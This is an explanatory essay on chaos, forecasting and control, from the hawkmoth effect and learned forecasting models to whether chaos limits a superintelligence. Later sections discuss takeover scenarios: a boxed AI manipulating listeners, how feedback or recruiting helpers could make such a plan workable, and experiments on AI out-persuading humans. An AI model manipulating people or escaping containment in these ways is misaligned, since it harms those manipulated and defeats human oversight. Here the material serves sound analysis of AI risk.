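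A forecaster with an instrument a hundred times worse would do better. An ensemble that starts between 0.087 and 0.187 still contains the true number at step 3 and at every later step. After *n* steps, an ensemble of starting width *w* has stretched to 2ⁿ × *w*, while the missing 0.01 has shifted it by 0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1). The shift is never more than 0.01/*w* times the ensemble's width. This limit is ten widths for the good instrument and a tenth of a width for the bad one. Once the initial error is smaller than the model's error, better data make the forecaster more confident but don't make the forecast more accurate.

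### The pond and the casino

Frigg and colleagues imagine a Senior Apprentice, who knows the true law but has imprecise observations, and a Freshman Apprentice, who has equally imprecise observations and a slightly wrong model of the law. The Freshman hopes that a model close to the truth will give probabilities close to the right ones.

The apprentices forecast the fish in a pond, where *x* is the population density as a fraction of its maximum and a generation lasts one week. The Freshman uses the logistic map, 4x(1 − x). The true law mixes in a tenth part of another curve:

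next x = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

This can be written more simply. If *q* is the number the Freshman's model gives for next week, the true number is q − 0.02q(1 − q). The model's error over one week is therefore at most 0.005, or half a per cent of the range, and the two curves nearly coincide on a graph.

Even with a perfect count of the fish, his forecast is far off by the tenth week. From a starting density of exactly 0.300, the model gives 0.022 after four weeks, when the true density is 0.025. After ten weeks the model gives 0.04, but the true density is 0.35.

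To test the probabilities, Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting states, all consistent with one true starting density, through both laws and divided the range into 32 equal bins. After two and four weeks, the two sets of results overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they did not overlap at all, so the Freshman's forecast gave almost no chance to what happened. The team then repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starts. They compared each pair of forecasts by *relative entropy*:

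S = Σ pF × ln(pF/pT)

Here pF is the Freshman's probability for a bin and pT is the Senior's. S is zero when the two agree everywhere. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities were in line with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and S was 7 or more in almost half of all cases. At S = 7, the bins he favours are typically about 1,100 times as likely under his forecast as under hers.

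The four-week forecasts look much safer, so the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the population will be in four weeks later. A winning bet pays the stake divided by the probability he gave that outcome, so a bet on an outcome with a probability of 1/4 returns four times the stake. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. The first always bets a tenth of his money on outcomes the Freshman gives a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on those below 1/256. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have multiplied their money at least tenfold and two are broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 different starts. It usually failed within a few rounds and never lasted beyond about 40.

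The casino loses to ignorant gamblers because errors in its odds do not cancel. Suppose the Freshman gives a 1 per cent chance to an outcome whose true chance is 5 per cent. A £1 bet on it pays £100 and returns £5 on average, so the casino loses £4. If he instead gives a 5 per cent chance to an outcome whose true chance is 1 per cent, the bet pays £20 and returns 20p on average, so the casino gains only 80p.

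He can survive by refusing to offer long odds. When he treated every probability below 0.05 as 0.05, two gamblers still won. With a floor of 0.1 only one did, and with a floor of 0.2 none did. The adjusted numbers are no longer probabilities, because an outcome at 0.95 and its opposite, raised from 0.05 to 0.2, add up to more than 1. Frigg and colleagues suggest that how much a forecaster must shorten the odds measures how inadequate the model is. A real forecaster has no demon to tell him the true law, so he would have to set the floor from past losses, much as an insurer does.

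The team adopted Erica Thompson's term *hawkmoth effect* for the damage that a small structural error does to a forecast. They consider it worse than the butterfly effect because a forecaster can respond to uncertainty about the starting state by giving probabilities, but they see no comparable response to an error in the equations.

### Is the pond typical?

A single pond is weak evidence about climate models, so Frigg and colleagues turned to theorems about *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations produces a system whose paths match the old ones one for one, each only slightly displaced. Maurício Peixoto showed in 1962 that every flow on a closed, two-sided surface has structurally stable flows arbitrarily close to it, but flows on these surfaces can't be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that the result fails in general,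 because some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume their models are not structurally stable until they can argue otherwise. They admitted that nobody had proved that structural instability leads to badly wrong probabilities, but called it plausible.

Critics attacked that step. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) objected to such a general argument, which would probably count against some projects in climate science. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that small changes in a model sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos would, but ask how common this is. They argue that a lack of structural stability does not imply large or typical errors.

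The logistic map with its constant set to 4 is not structurally stable, since there are constants arbitrarily close to 4 for which the numbers settle into a repeating cycle. But these constants are rare near 4. Michael Jakobson's work in 1981 implies that the share of constants that keep the motion chaotic approaches 100 per cent as one gets closer to 4. So a theorem that some nearby model behaves differently doesn't show that a modeller is likely to have picked that model.

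The true law of the pond and the Freshman's model both rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, with the peak at one half, and their paths match one for one, so the example does not involve structural instability. Every true path stays within about 0.005 of its matching model path forever, but the two start from slightly different numbers. The Freshman's forecast fails because he runs the model from the true starting state, which belongs to a different model path. The same thing happens in the doubling example above, even though the doubling map is structurally stable. So the theorems are a poor guide to when such forecasts fail, and the practical warning also applies to structurally stable chaotic systems.

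The result also depends on the ensemble's initial width, because errors in the logistic map double every week on average. If any bins are still empty after eight weeks, the Freshman's ensemble must have been less than about 0.012 wide at the start, which is not much more than twice the model's largest one-week error. If he had known a mid-range density only to within 0.05 either way, the ensemble would have covered the whole range after about five weeks. His forecast would have been useless by then, but not confidently wrong. The demonstration therefore applies to a forecaster who measures very precisely but has not allowed for faults in the model.

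Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that the criticisms fail. They restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits in principle its ability to give probabilities fit for making decisions. A modeller must still find out how large the effect is in a particular model, which was the critics' question. Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that writers use "hawkmoth effect" broadly, and sometimes loosely, for the combination of structural error and structural instability.

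Weather services can check for model error by comparing each day's probabilities with what happens. If model error made their ensembles confidently wrong, the true weather would keep falling outside the ensemble's range. The random changes they make to the model's physics during a run also widen the ensemble to allow for errors in the equations. There is no such record of forecasts and outcomes for a projection for 2080. Frigg and colleagues questioned UKCP09, a British project that offered probabilities for details such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They stressed that their doubts about such details did not extend to human-caused warming, for which there is evidence from basic physics and observations.

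Giving each possible model a probability and averaging their forecasts can't guarantee correct forecast probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how to spread probability over it, and that the models people actually try may not include a correct one. Averaging can still improve on a single model when the models make different mistakes, as it did in the British tests of blended temperature forecasts.

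### When a wrong path is still a good sample

Long simulations of chaotic systems have a milder version of the Freshman's problem, because the computer rounds its numbers at every step. In Lorenz's three equations, the computed path leaves the intended one within a few dozen time units, yet researchers routinely run such simulations for far longer and trust the averages. They can often do so because of *shadowing*, meaning that a computed path that has left the intended one may still stay close to another true path that started from a slightly different state.

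In the doubling example, raising the starting number by 0.005 makes up for the first omission of 0.01, because the first doubling turns 0.005 into 0.01. The second omission needs only 0.0025, since that amount is doubled twice, and the third needs 0.00125. All the corrections together come to 0.01, so a model started from 0.147 stays within 0.01 of the true path however long it runs. The total correction is this small because doubling amplifies each correction, just as it amplifies the errors that ruin the forecast from 0.137.

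Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved that shadowing holds for all time in *uniformly hyperbolic* systems. In these systems, the directions in which errors grow and shrink are clearly separated everywhere, and the rates of growth and shrinking never fall to zero. Most systems that scientists simulate are not uniformly hyperbolic. Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi showed in 1987 that computed paths of the logistic map can stay close to true paths for millions of steps, even for constants where the theorem does not apply.

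In some systems, the number of directions in which errors grow changes from place to place. A correction that works in one region can become useless in the next, and no true path stays close to the computed one for long. In 2002, Tim Sauer described how tiny computing errors in such systems can cause errors several orders of magnitude larger in the long-run statistics.

Shadowing alone does not guarantee correct averages, because the shadowing path may be atypical. For example, a computer's run of the doubling map exactly follows the true path of the stored starting number, but that path ends at 0, so its average is wrong.

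Averages can also be right without shadowing. Suppose a computer runs the system that adds √2 − 1, or 0.41421356…, at each step, but uses 0.4142 instead. After about 37,000 steps the computed number is half the range away from the true one, and changing the starting number would not prevent the drift. Yet both paths spread evenly over the range, so both have an average close to 0.5.

In the pond example, the model's long-run statistics are nearly right even though its equations are wrong. Frigg and colleagues found that by 16 and 32 weeks the two apprentices' forecasts had become similar again, and both resembled the logistic map's long-run distribution. The true long-run average density is about 0.4975, compared with 0.5 in the model. The Freshman would therefore do well using the model to sell insurance against a poor average catch over many years, even though using it to run a casino ruined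 him. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar laws need not have similar long-run distributions, and that the real climate has no fixed distribution while conditions are changing.

### Models learned from data

A forecaster might hope to avoid errors in the equations by learning the system's rule from a record of its behaviour instead. *Reservoir computing* made this look promising. Researchers feed the record into a large network whose internal connections are random and fixed. They adjust only the weights in the final sum of the network's internal values, until that sum gives the next entry in the record. To forecast further ahead, they feed each forecast back in as the next input.

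Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes the flickering of a flame front. They trained their network only on data simulated from the equation, without giving it the equation itself, and its forecasts stayed close to the simulation for about eight Lyapunov times. A small error grows about 3,000-fold in that time, so the learned rule must have been very accurate, though it still had a small structural error.

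In 2023 William Gilpin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems. Large general-purpose neural networks did best, and some of their forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. When training data were scarce, methods with some physics built in still had an advantage. Horizons this long require almost perfect data, since by the horizon formula, 24 Lyapunov times require a starting error about 26 billion times smaller than the tolerated error. If an instrument is accurate to 1 per cent of the range and the user can tolerate an error of 30 per cent, the horizon is 3.4 Lyapunov times, however good the learned rule is.

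A model that forecasts well in the short run can still get the long-run behaviour wrong. In a 2017 study of Lorenz's equations, Pathak and colleagues compared two reservoirs that differed in a single setting. Both gave good forecasts at first, but only one reproduced the system's long-run behaviour. Fitting a network to predict the next step does not directly train it to reproduce the system's behaviour over thousands of steps, so researchers need to test the two abilities separately.

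Newer networks learn from many systems, then forecast an unfamiliar one from a short stretch of its record without further training. Panda, which Gilpin and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned from about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems and could forecast new ones, including some fluid-like systems of a type absent from its training. Researchers disagree about how well general-purpose forecasting networks preserve long-run statistics. Yuanzhao Zhang and Gilpin found that large ones often kept the shape of the motion after their forecasts of the path had failed. Christoph Hemmer and Daniel Durstewitz (2025) found that such networks often failed to preserve the long-run behaviour, and built a much smaller one, DynaMix, to reproduce it.

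Zhang and Gilpin reported in 2025 that a simple method often beats leading general-purpose networks, which casts some doubt on what these networks have learned. The method finds the earlier stretch of the record that best matches the recent past and copies what came next. It applies Maxwell's maxim that like antecedents lead to like consequents, and it needs no theory of the system. But it needs much longer records as systems grow more complicated. If the motion fills a region of *D* dimensions, a record a thousand times as long makes the closest match about 1000^(1/D) times closer. That factor is about 32 in two dimensions, which adds 3.5 Lyapunov times to the forecast, but only 2 in ten dimensions, which adds 0.7.

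A record also contains little information about states the system has not visited. In 2023 Zhang and Sean Cornelius tested reservoir computers on a pendulum that can come to rest at any of several magnets. The networks often failed to predict which magnet the pendulum would stop at, despite plenty of data, unless the researchers had built the right form of the magnetic forces into them. Even a small error in that form spoiled the predictions.

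## Would chaos limit what a superintelligence could do?

The horizon formula implies that even the most intelligent forecaster of a chaotic system gains only a little time from each improvement in the data. Heninger and Johnson used this to question the common assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything, arguing that some skills have a limit that even a superintelligence could not exceed. They define a superintelligence as something that can have any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing power but must still obey the laws of physics.

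### From unpredictable systems to low ceilings

Their argument has four steps.

1. Some systems amplify very small uncertainties, in some cases from the size of an atom to everyday size.
2. No intelligence can remove all the uncertainty at the start, because thermal motion and quantum mechanics set a minimum.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the details of these systems for long.
4. Planning depends on predicting what one's actions will lead to, so extra intelligence is much less useful where prediction fails.

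*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts by the same two authors, compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human skill, and computers have been ahead since 1997. Pinball is their example of a task with a low limit on how well anyone can do, because nobody can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead.

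Heninger and Johnson had in mind a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. They call such a plan ridiculous because a chaotic system somewhere in the chain would make the outcome unpredictable. They admit that few people's worries about AI depend on this story, and that they had heard it but never found it in print.

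AI Impacts also acknowledges that a superintelligence could often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and might find patterns that people have missed. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic. Even when a system is chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or choose which pattern of motion occurs. AI Impacts concludes that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

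In 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term goals, where no one can do better than rules of thumb. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that human leaders advised by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

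AI Impacts accepts only part of this argument. A long time horizon makes a task unpredictable only if the system is chaotic or complex enough, and finding good rules of thumb can take great intelligence. The Swedish data also have another explanation, since a chief executive may need charm as well as intelligence, and people who have more of one may have less of the other. Heninger and Johnson think chaos narrows the gap between people and a superintelligence, but they think it unlikely that people with narrow AI could keep up, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

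### Is the brain chaotic?

The argument would matter most if it applied to people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone whose responses it could not predict, and that chaos might make it impossible to copy a brain on a computer.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in nerve cells. Much of the early work used the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across its membrane. The equations can produce steady, regular or chaotic behaviour. Experiments on the axon gave similar results, though some used electrical or chemical conditions that don't occur in a living squid. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, researchers found chaos in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

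The same tissue can respond regularly or chaotically depending on how it is stimulated. Daniel Crevier and Markus Meister flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below nine flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response became chaotic. Repeated doubling of the period is a well-known route to chaos.

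The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Each scalp electrode picks up the activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the signal's normal irregularity is chaos or noise. The signal becomes simpler during an epileptic seizure, and AI Impacts considers it clearly chaotic then, with errors that double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Heninger and Johnson infer from such figures that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second. But this confuses how fast errors grow with how long the copy would keep matching. An error of one part in a billion takes about 30 doublings to become as large as the signal, which is 9 to 15 seconds at the seizure's rate and less than a third of a second at the guinea pig neurons' rate. We can't infer from either figure when the person's behaviour would change. For example,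 two copies of a mathematician could differ in the timing of millions of nerve impulses and still give the same answer to seven times eight.

It also matters whether chaos amplifies uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about behaviour. A computer prevents this at the level of its bits, because each circuit pulls its voltage back towards the value for 0 or 1, so small disturbances die out. Heninger and Johnson found no level of the brain that always prevents it. They think it likely that, in some part of the brain and in some circumstances, uncertainty is amplified through every level, but they could not show a case of this.

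### Could a computer do without the chaos?

A *whole brain emulation* would be a simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular brain. If individual neurons amplify smaller disturbances in ways that affect behaviour, a simple model of each neuron would not be enough, and the builders would have to simulate proteins or even atoms. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power required that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second, with the highest for simulating the random motion of molecules. Some people use the difficulty of emulation as an upper limit on the difficulty of building human-level AI, so Heninger and Johnson infer that such AI may be harder to build than those people think.

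A commenter on their essay objected that nothing useful a brain does can depend on the unpredictable details. Brains have let people travel to the Moon and survive in Antarctica, and the commenter argued that these abilities must follow some regular principle that a programmer could also use. Chaos might help by making behaviour random, but a random number generator could do that just as well.

This objection is persuasive because the brain's molecular noise is different every day, so a skill that works every day cannot require one particular pattern of noise. In the doubling map, replacing the distant digits with coin tosses gives a different path with the same statistics. Similarly, a simulated chess player with random numbers in place of molecular detail might play as well as the original while choosing different moves. The simulation would be a working mind even though it would fail to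 predict what that person does.

There is some evidence that brains use chaos for more than randomness. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a smell it has learned. AI Impacts describes this as a form of memory in which each smell has its own repeating pattern. But the repeating pattern is the useful part, and a program could reproduce it because it is predictable.

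The objection has two limits. First, the random numbers would need the right statistics, and Heninger and Johnson point out that in a brain those statistics may themselves change chaotically. Second, the objection would not apply to a brain that computes with quantum effects, because ordinary computers seem unable to imitate some quantum computations in a practical amount of time, even with random numbers. AI Impacts cites photosynthesis and birds' magnetic sense as cases where living things use quantum effects, but knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

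### What good pinball players do

The most serious objections concern the fourth step, from prediction to planning. In his essay on pinball, Heninger wrote that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently well. He then described how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where it bounces chaotically.

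The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this refutes the claim. According to Branwen, the best players can keep a ball in play for days, and their main limit is fatigue. They can't predict 12 bounces off the disks any better than a beginner can, but they rarely need to. Heninger had remarked that the result is a boring game, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to score points. Someone who cared only about the score might also use a magnet or open the machine.

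Branwen also argued that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can partly replace one another. Left alone, the turbulent hot plasma in a fusion reactor would hit the wall in a fraction of a second. Fairly simple controllers can hold it in place because they adjust the magnetic field thousands of times a second. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Japan built a robot hand that always beats people at rock-paper-scissors. A fast camera detects the shape the person's hand is starting to make, and the robot forms the winning shape too quickly for the person to notice the delay, so it does not need to predict the person's choice.

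Other critics pointed out that the argument would apply to people just as much. If planning required detailed prediction and chaos made such prediction impossible, humans could not plan either, yet they build bridges and run vaccination campaigns. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would need to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world worth using, which Heninger and Johnson don't claim.

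They would reply that they set out to prove only that some limits on prediction exist, and they are right about that. Nobody could predict the path of a pinball after 30 free bounces. But a limit on predicting one system need not prevent anyone from achieving a goal, because there are usually other ways to reach it.

### Control with very small pushes

Chaos can make a system easier to control. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described how to hold a chaotic system in a regular motion with very small adjustments. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, all of them unstable. The controller chooses one, waits until the system comes close to it, and then nudges the system back toward the path at each step. William Ditto and colleagues soon used the method to steady a metal ribbon swaying chaotically in a magnetic field.

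The logistic map, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step, shows how little a controller needs. The map sends 0.75 to itself, but a small error there roughly doubles at each step. A controller that can measure x to within 0.0001 and change the 4 by up to 0.01 can still keep x near 0.75 once x comes close enough.

1. It waits until the number comes within about 0.0009 of 0.75. From a random start this takes roughly 1,500 steps on average.
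2. It then changes the 4 at every step by 10.7 times the measured distance from 0.75, raising it if the number is too high and lowering it if the number is too low. This cancels the doubling.
3. Only the measuring error remains. It too doubles once before the next correction, so the number stays within about 0.0002 of 0.75 for as long as the controller keeps working.

With the same instrument, a forecaster who didn't intervene would lose track of the number after about 12 steps. A controller allowed to change the 4 by up to 0.1 would also wait only about a tenth as long.

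Small pushes can also send a system somewhere new. In the 1980s, NASA's flight controllers redirected an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet using small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon. The satellite could not have carried enough fuel to go directly, but its path near the Earth and Moon was so sensitive that small changes were enough.

### How much information does control require?

Control theory gives an exact minimum for the information a controller needs. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the equation

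next X = aX + Z − U

Here X is the system's distance from its target, *a* is the factor by which errors grow at each step, Z is a random disturbance, and U is the correction. At each step the controller receives one of M possible messages about X. If Z always stays between −B and B, a short calculation gives the minimum.

1. Suppose the controller knows that X lies somewhere in a range of width W. A message that says which of M equal parts it lies in reduces the width to W/M.
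2. By the next step the system has stretched this to aW/M, and the disturbance has added up to 2B. The correction moves the range back towards the target but does not narrow it.
3. If M is greater than *a*, the width settles at 2B/(1 − a/M). If M is smaller than *a*, the width grows without limit.

Since one of M possible messages carries log₂ M bits, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step. This result is called the *data-rate theorem*. Kostina and colleagues proved that the smallest number of possible messages that works is the whole-number part of *a* plus one, even if the disturbances have no upper limit, as long as very large ones are rare enough. For the pinball, *a* is 5, so the theorem's limit is about 2.3 bits per bounce, the same amount that a forecaster loses. If the number of possible messages is the same at every bounce, the controller needs six, or about 2.6 bits.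 If messages can vary in length, an average of about 2.3 bits is enough.

Suppose a controller can adjust the ball's path after each bounce, and vibration shifts the ball by up to a tenth of a millimetre each time. If the controller receives one of six possible messages at each bounce, it can keep the ball within 0.6 millimetres of its intended path indefinitely. Ten possible messages reduce that to 0.2 millimetres. With only four, the uncertainty grows by at least a quarter at every bounce until the controller loses track of the ball. Even a cheap camera provides far more information. If it locates the ball to the nearest millimetre on a table half a metre wide, it distinguishes 500 positions, or about nine bits.

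Controlling a system with several unstable directions, such as the hundred doubling maps, requires the sum of the rates for all of them. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that the same formula gives the minimum for holding a nonlinear system at a resting point, but that bringing such a system under control from any starting state is a different problem. The theorem also assumes that the controller can make strong enough corrections, whereas a pinball player can't reach the ball while it is between two disks, even with a perfect view of it.

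The disturbance Z in the equation is random, and the controller never predicts it. A controller can wait until a disturbance is large enough to see and then correct it, provided it acts before the disturbance grows too large to reverse. This undermines part of Heninger and Johnson's argument for AI Impacts, which says that if chaos amplifies atomic uncertainty to everyday size, a controller would have to make atom-sized corrections inside the brain. Controlling every neuron would still require observations and corrections every few milliseconds, which no one can make through conversation. But influencing a vote or a purchase doesn't require controlling every neuron.

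### How far ahead does a planner need to see?

In 2021, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied the value of forecasts at different ranges. They argued that people often confuse great uncertainty about the distant future with a need for long-range forecasts. If decision makers can change course over time, short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones. How well this works depends on how costly it is to adjust.

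For example, suppose a town's demand for electricity changes each year by an independent random amount, typically one megawatt up or down. A company that rents generators by the year needs only a one-year forecast, which will typically be wrong by one megawatt. A company that builds a power station to last 25 years needs a forecast for that whole period. Its forecast for the last year will typically be wrong by five megawatts, because the typical size of the total change grows with the square root of the number of years. This company would pay a great deal for a better forecast. A superintelligence that could adjust quickly, using few resources, would be more like the first company and have less need for long-range forecasts.

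Critics of Heninger and Johnson often quote John von Neumann as saying that what we cannot predict, we shall control. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the remark to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, where it reads "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The words are Dyson's own description, from memory, of a talk that von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950.

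The fuller version also means something different, because von Neumann was talking about the weather and his plan relied on prediction. As Dyson recalled, computers would find the places where the air was unstable, and aeroplanes with smoke generators would warm or cool the air there to stop a hurricane before it formed. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s, but nobody has managed it.

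Dyson blamed chaos, because a small push usually moves chaotic weather into another motion that is just as unpredictable. That objection works against a single push, but Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method uses repeated pushes. A weather controller would have to keep measuring and correcting a vast number of unstable motions at once, using aircraft that are weak compared with a storm. So the remark is evidence of what von Neumann hoped for, but doesn't show that every unstable system can be controlled.

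### Can AI persuade people it cannot predict?

Heninger and Johnson's claim about manipulation can now be compared with experiments. They suggested that a superintelligence might persuade someone by emulating them, testing many messages on the emulation and using the most effective one. This method is impossible if emulation is. AI Impacts considers it plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, a check Heninger and Johnson had not done.

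Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which a total of 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift relative to that of people who chatted about something non-political.

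| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Human skill is therefore not close to the limit for this kind of persuasion.

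The AI systems followed a general instruction to persuade by providing information and replied to what each person wrote, without emulating anyone. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information they gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write at the length and speed of the debaters, they made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

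Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. A campaign that reached 1,000 similar opponents could expect to win over about 480 of them for the moment, give or take about 16 if they responded independently. The campaign would need to forecast only the average response, not which people would change their minds, and chaos in individual brains doesn't prevent such a forecast.

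The results also hold for a small decision about real money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

But the experiments don't show the "precise, long-term control" that Heninger and Johnson had in mind. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

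This fading is not evidence of chaos, because the average would fall whether people drifted back to their old opinions, as a stable system does after a push, or later events scattered their opinions unpredictably. Either way, a persuader seeking lasting change would probably have to keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it. The participants were paid volunteers who wrote to strangers, so the results may not hold for people who would avoid such a conversation or who are listening to someone they trust.

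### Plans made without feedback

Heninger and Johnson's argument is strongest against plans that must be fixed entirely at the start. To send a pinball along a chosen path for 30 bounces, a player would have to place it to within about 3 × 10⁻²³ metres, because any error grows about fivefold at each bounce and 5³⁰ is nearly 10²¹. The uncertainty principle rules this out, because it limits precision for a steel ball to around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. No amount of intelligence would overcome that limit, but a controller that could see and correct the ball at every bounce could keep it on such a path for much longer.

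Feedback helps in much the same way when the steps of a plan are uncertain for reasons other than chaos. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each independently works nine times in ten. The whole plan works about 35 per cent of the time if the planner can't check on progress, but about 90 per cent of the time if the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once.

The story of the boxed AI therefore fails if the AI makes one remark and then loses contact with the world. It becomes more plausible if the AI can keep talking, see what happens and change its plan, or if it can recruit a person or another program to do this for it. The AI could also choose a plan that works under many conditions, as chemists did with Maxwell's gun-cotton, so that it would not need to know which ones will occur. Restricting what an AI can observe and do would limit its control over an unstable system, however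 intelligent it was.

People can also use unpredictability to protect themselves. Suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and the second wins if the choices match. If the first player decides by tossing a fair coin, the second can't expect to win more than half the time, however intelligent it is. This works only if the second player chooses before seeing how the coin landed. Ishikawa's robot would beat someone who used dice to choose between rock, paper and scissors, because it sees their hand before choosing.

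## Is the progress of AI a stable trend or an unstable process?

People who forecast AI progress also have to decide whether they are predicting a specific path or an average. Some measures of progress have risen so steadily that a forecaster could extend them in a straight line. But AI systems now help build their successors, and a self-reinforcing process can look like a steady trend for years before it departs from one.

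### Averages and single paths

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Averaging helps make this rise steady, because a model that does unusually well on one test may do badly on another, and these differences partly cancel.

The inputs to AI have also grown steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. On the paper's figures, tripling computing adds about 7 index points, and a four- to fivefold increase adds about 9 to 10. Together, these gains would raise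 the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the observed rise.

The steady trend is therefore closer to Lorenz's second kind of prediction, which depends on outside conditions. If the computing power used for training stopped growing, progress would slow to about 7 points a year by the same arithmetic. Even this may be an overestimate, since some new algorithms are much more useful in very large training runs.

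Particular abilities are harder to predict. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems when people have 8 to 40 hours, but do poorly on complex debugging. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with budgets of up to $10,000. Earlier contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the AI models added only a little. Nobody could have predicted either result from the index. Firms and incidents are even harder to predict, because a few decisions can determine the outcome and there is little to average over.

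Nobody seems to have shown that AI progress is chaotic in the technical sense. That would require a law of motion under which histories that start close together keep separating while staying within bounds. AI has had only one history, and it is one of steep growth. Most of the uncertainty about its progress comes from not knowing the right equation or the values of its constants.

### An error in the growth rate

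METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, each fitted to data from a different starting date. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times, since log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4.

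| Record used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 665 days |

The forecaster also doesn't know the starting horizon exactly. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. Starting from the upper bound would bring the working month forward by 105 days at the fastest growth rate and 233 days at the slowest. This shift is the same however distant the milestone, because under steady exponential growth a starting error remains the same proportion of the horizon. The effect of an error in the growth rate increases with the distance to the milestone, and for one ten doublings away, the fastest and slowest rates give dates almost three years apart.

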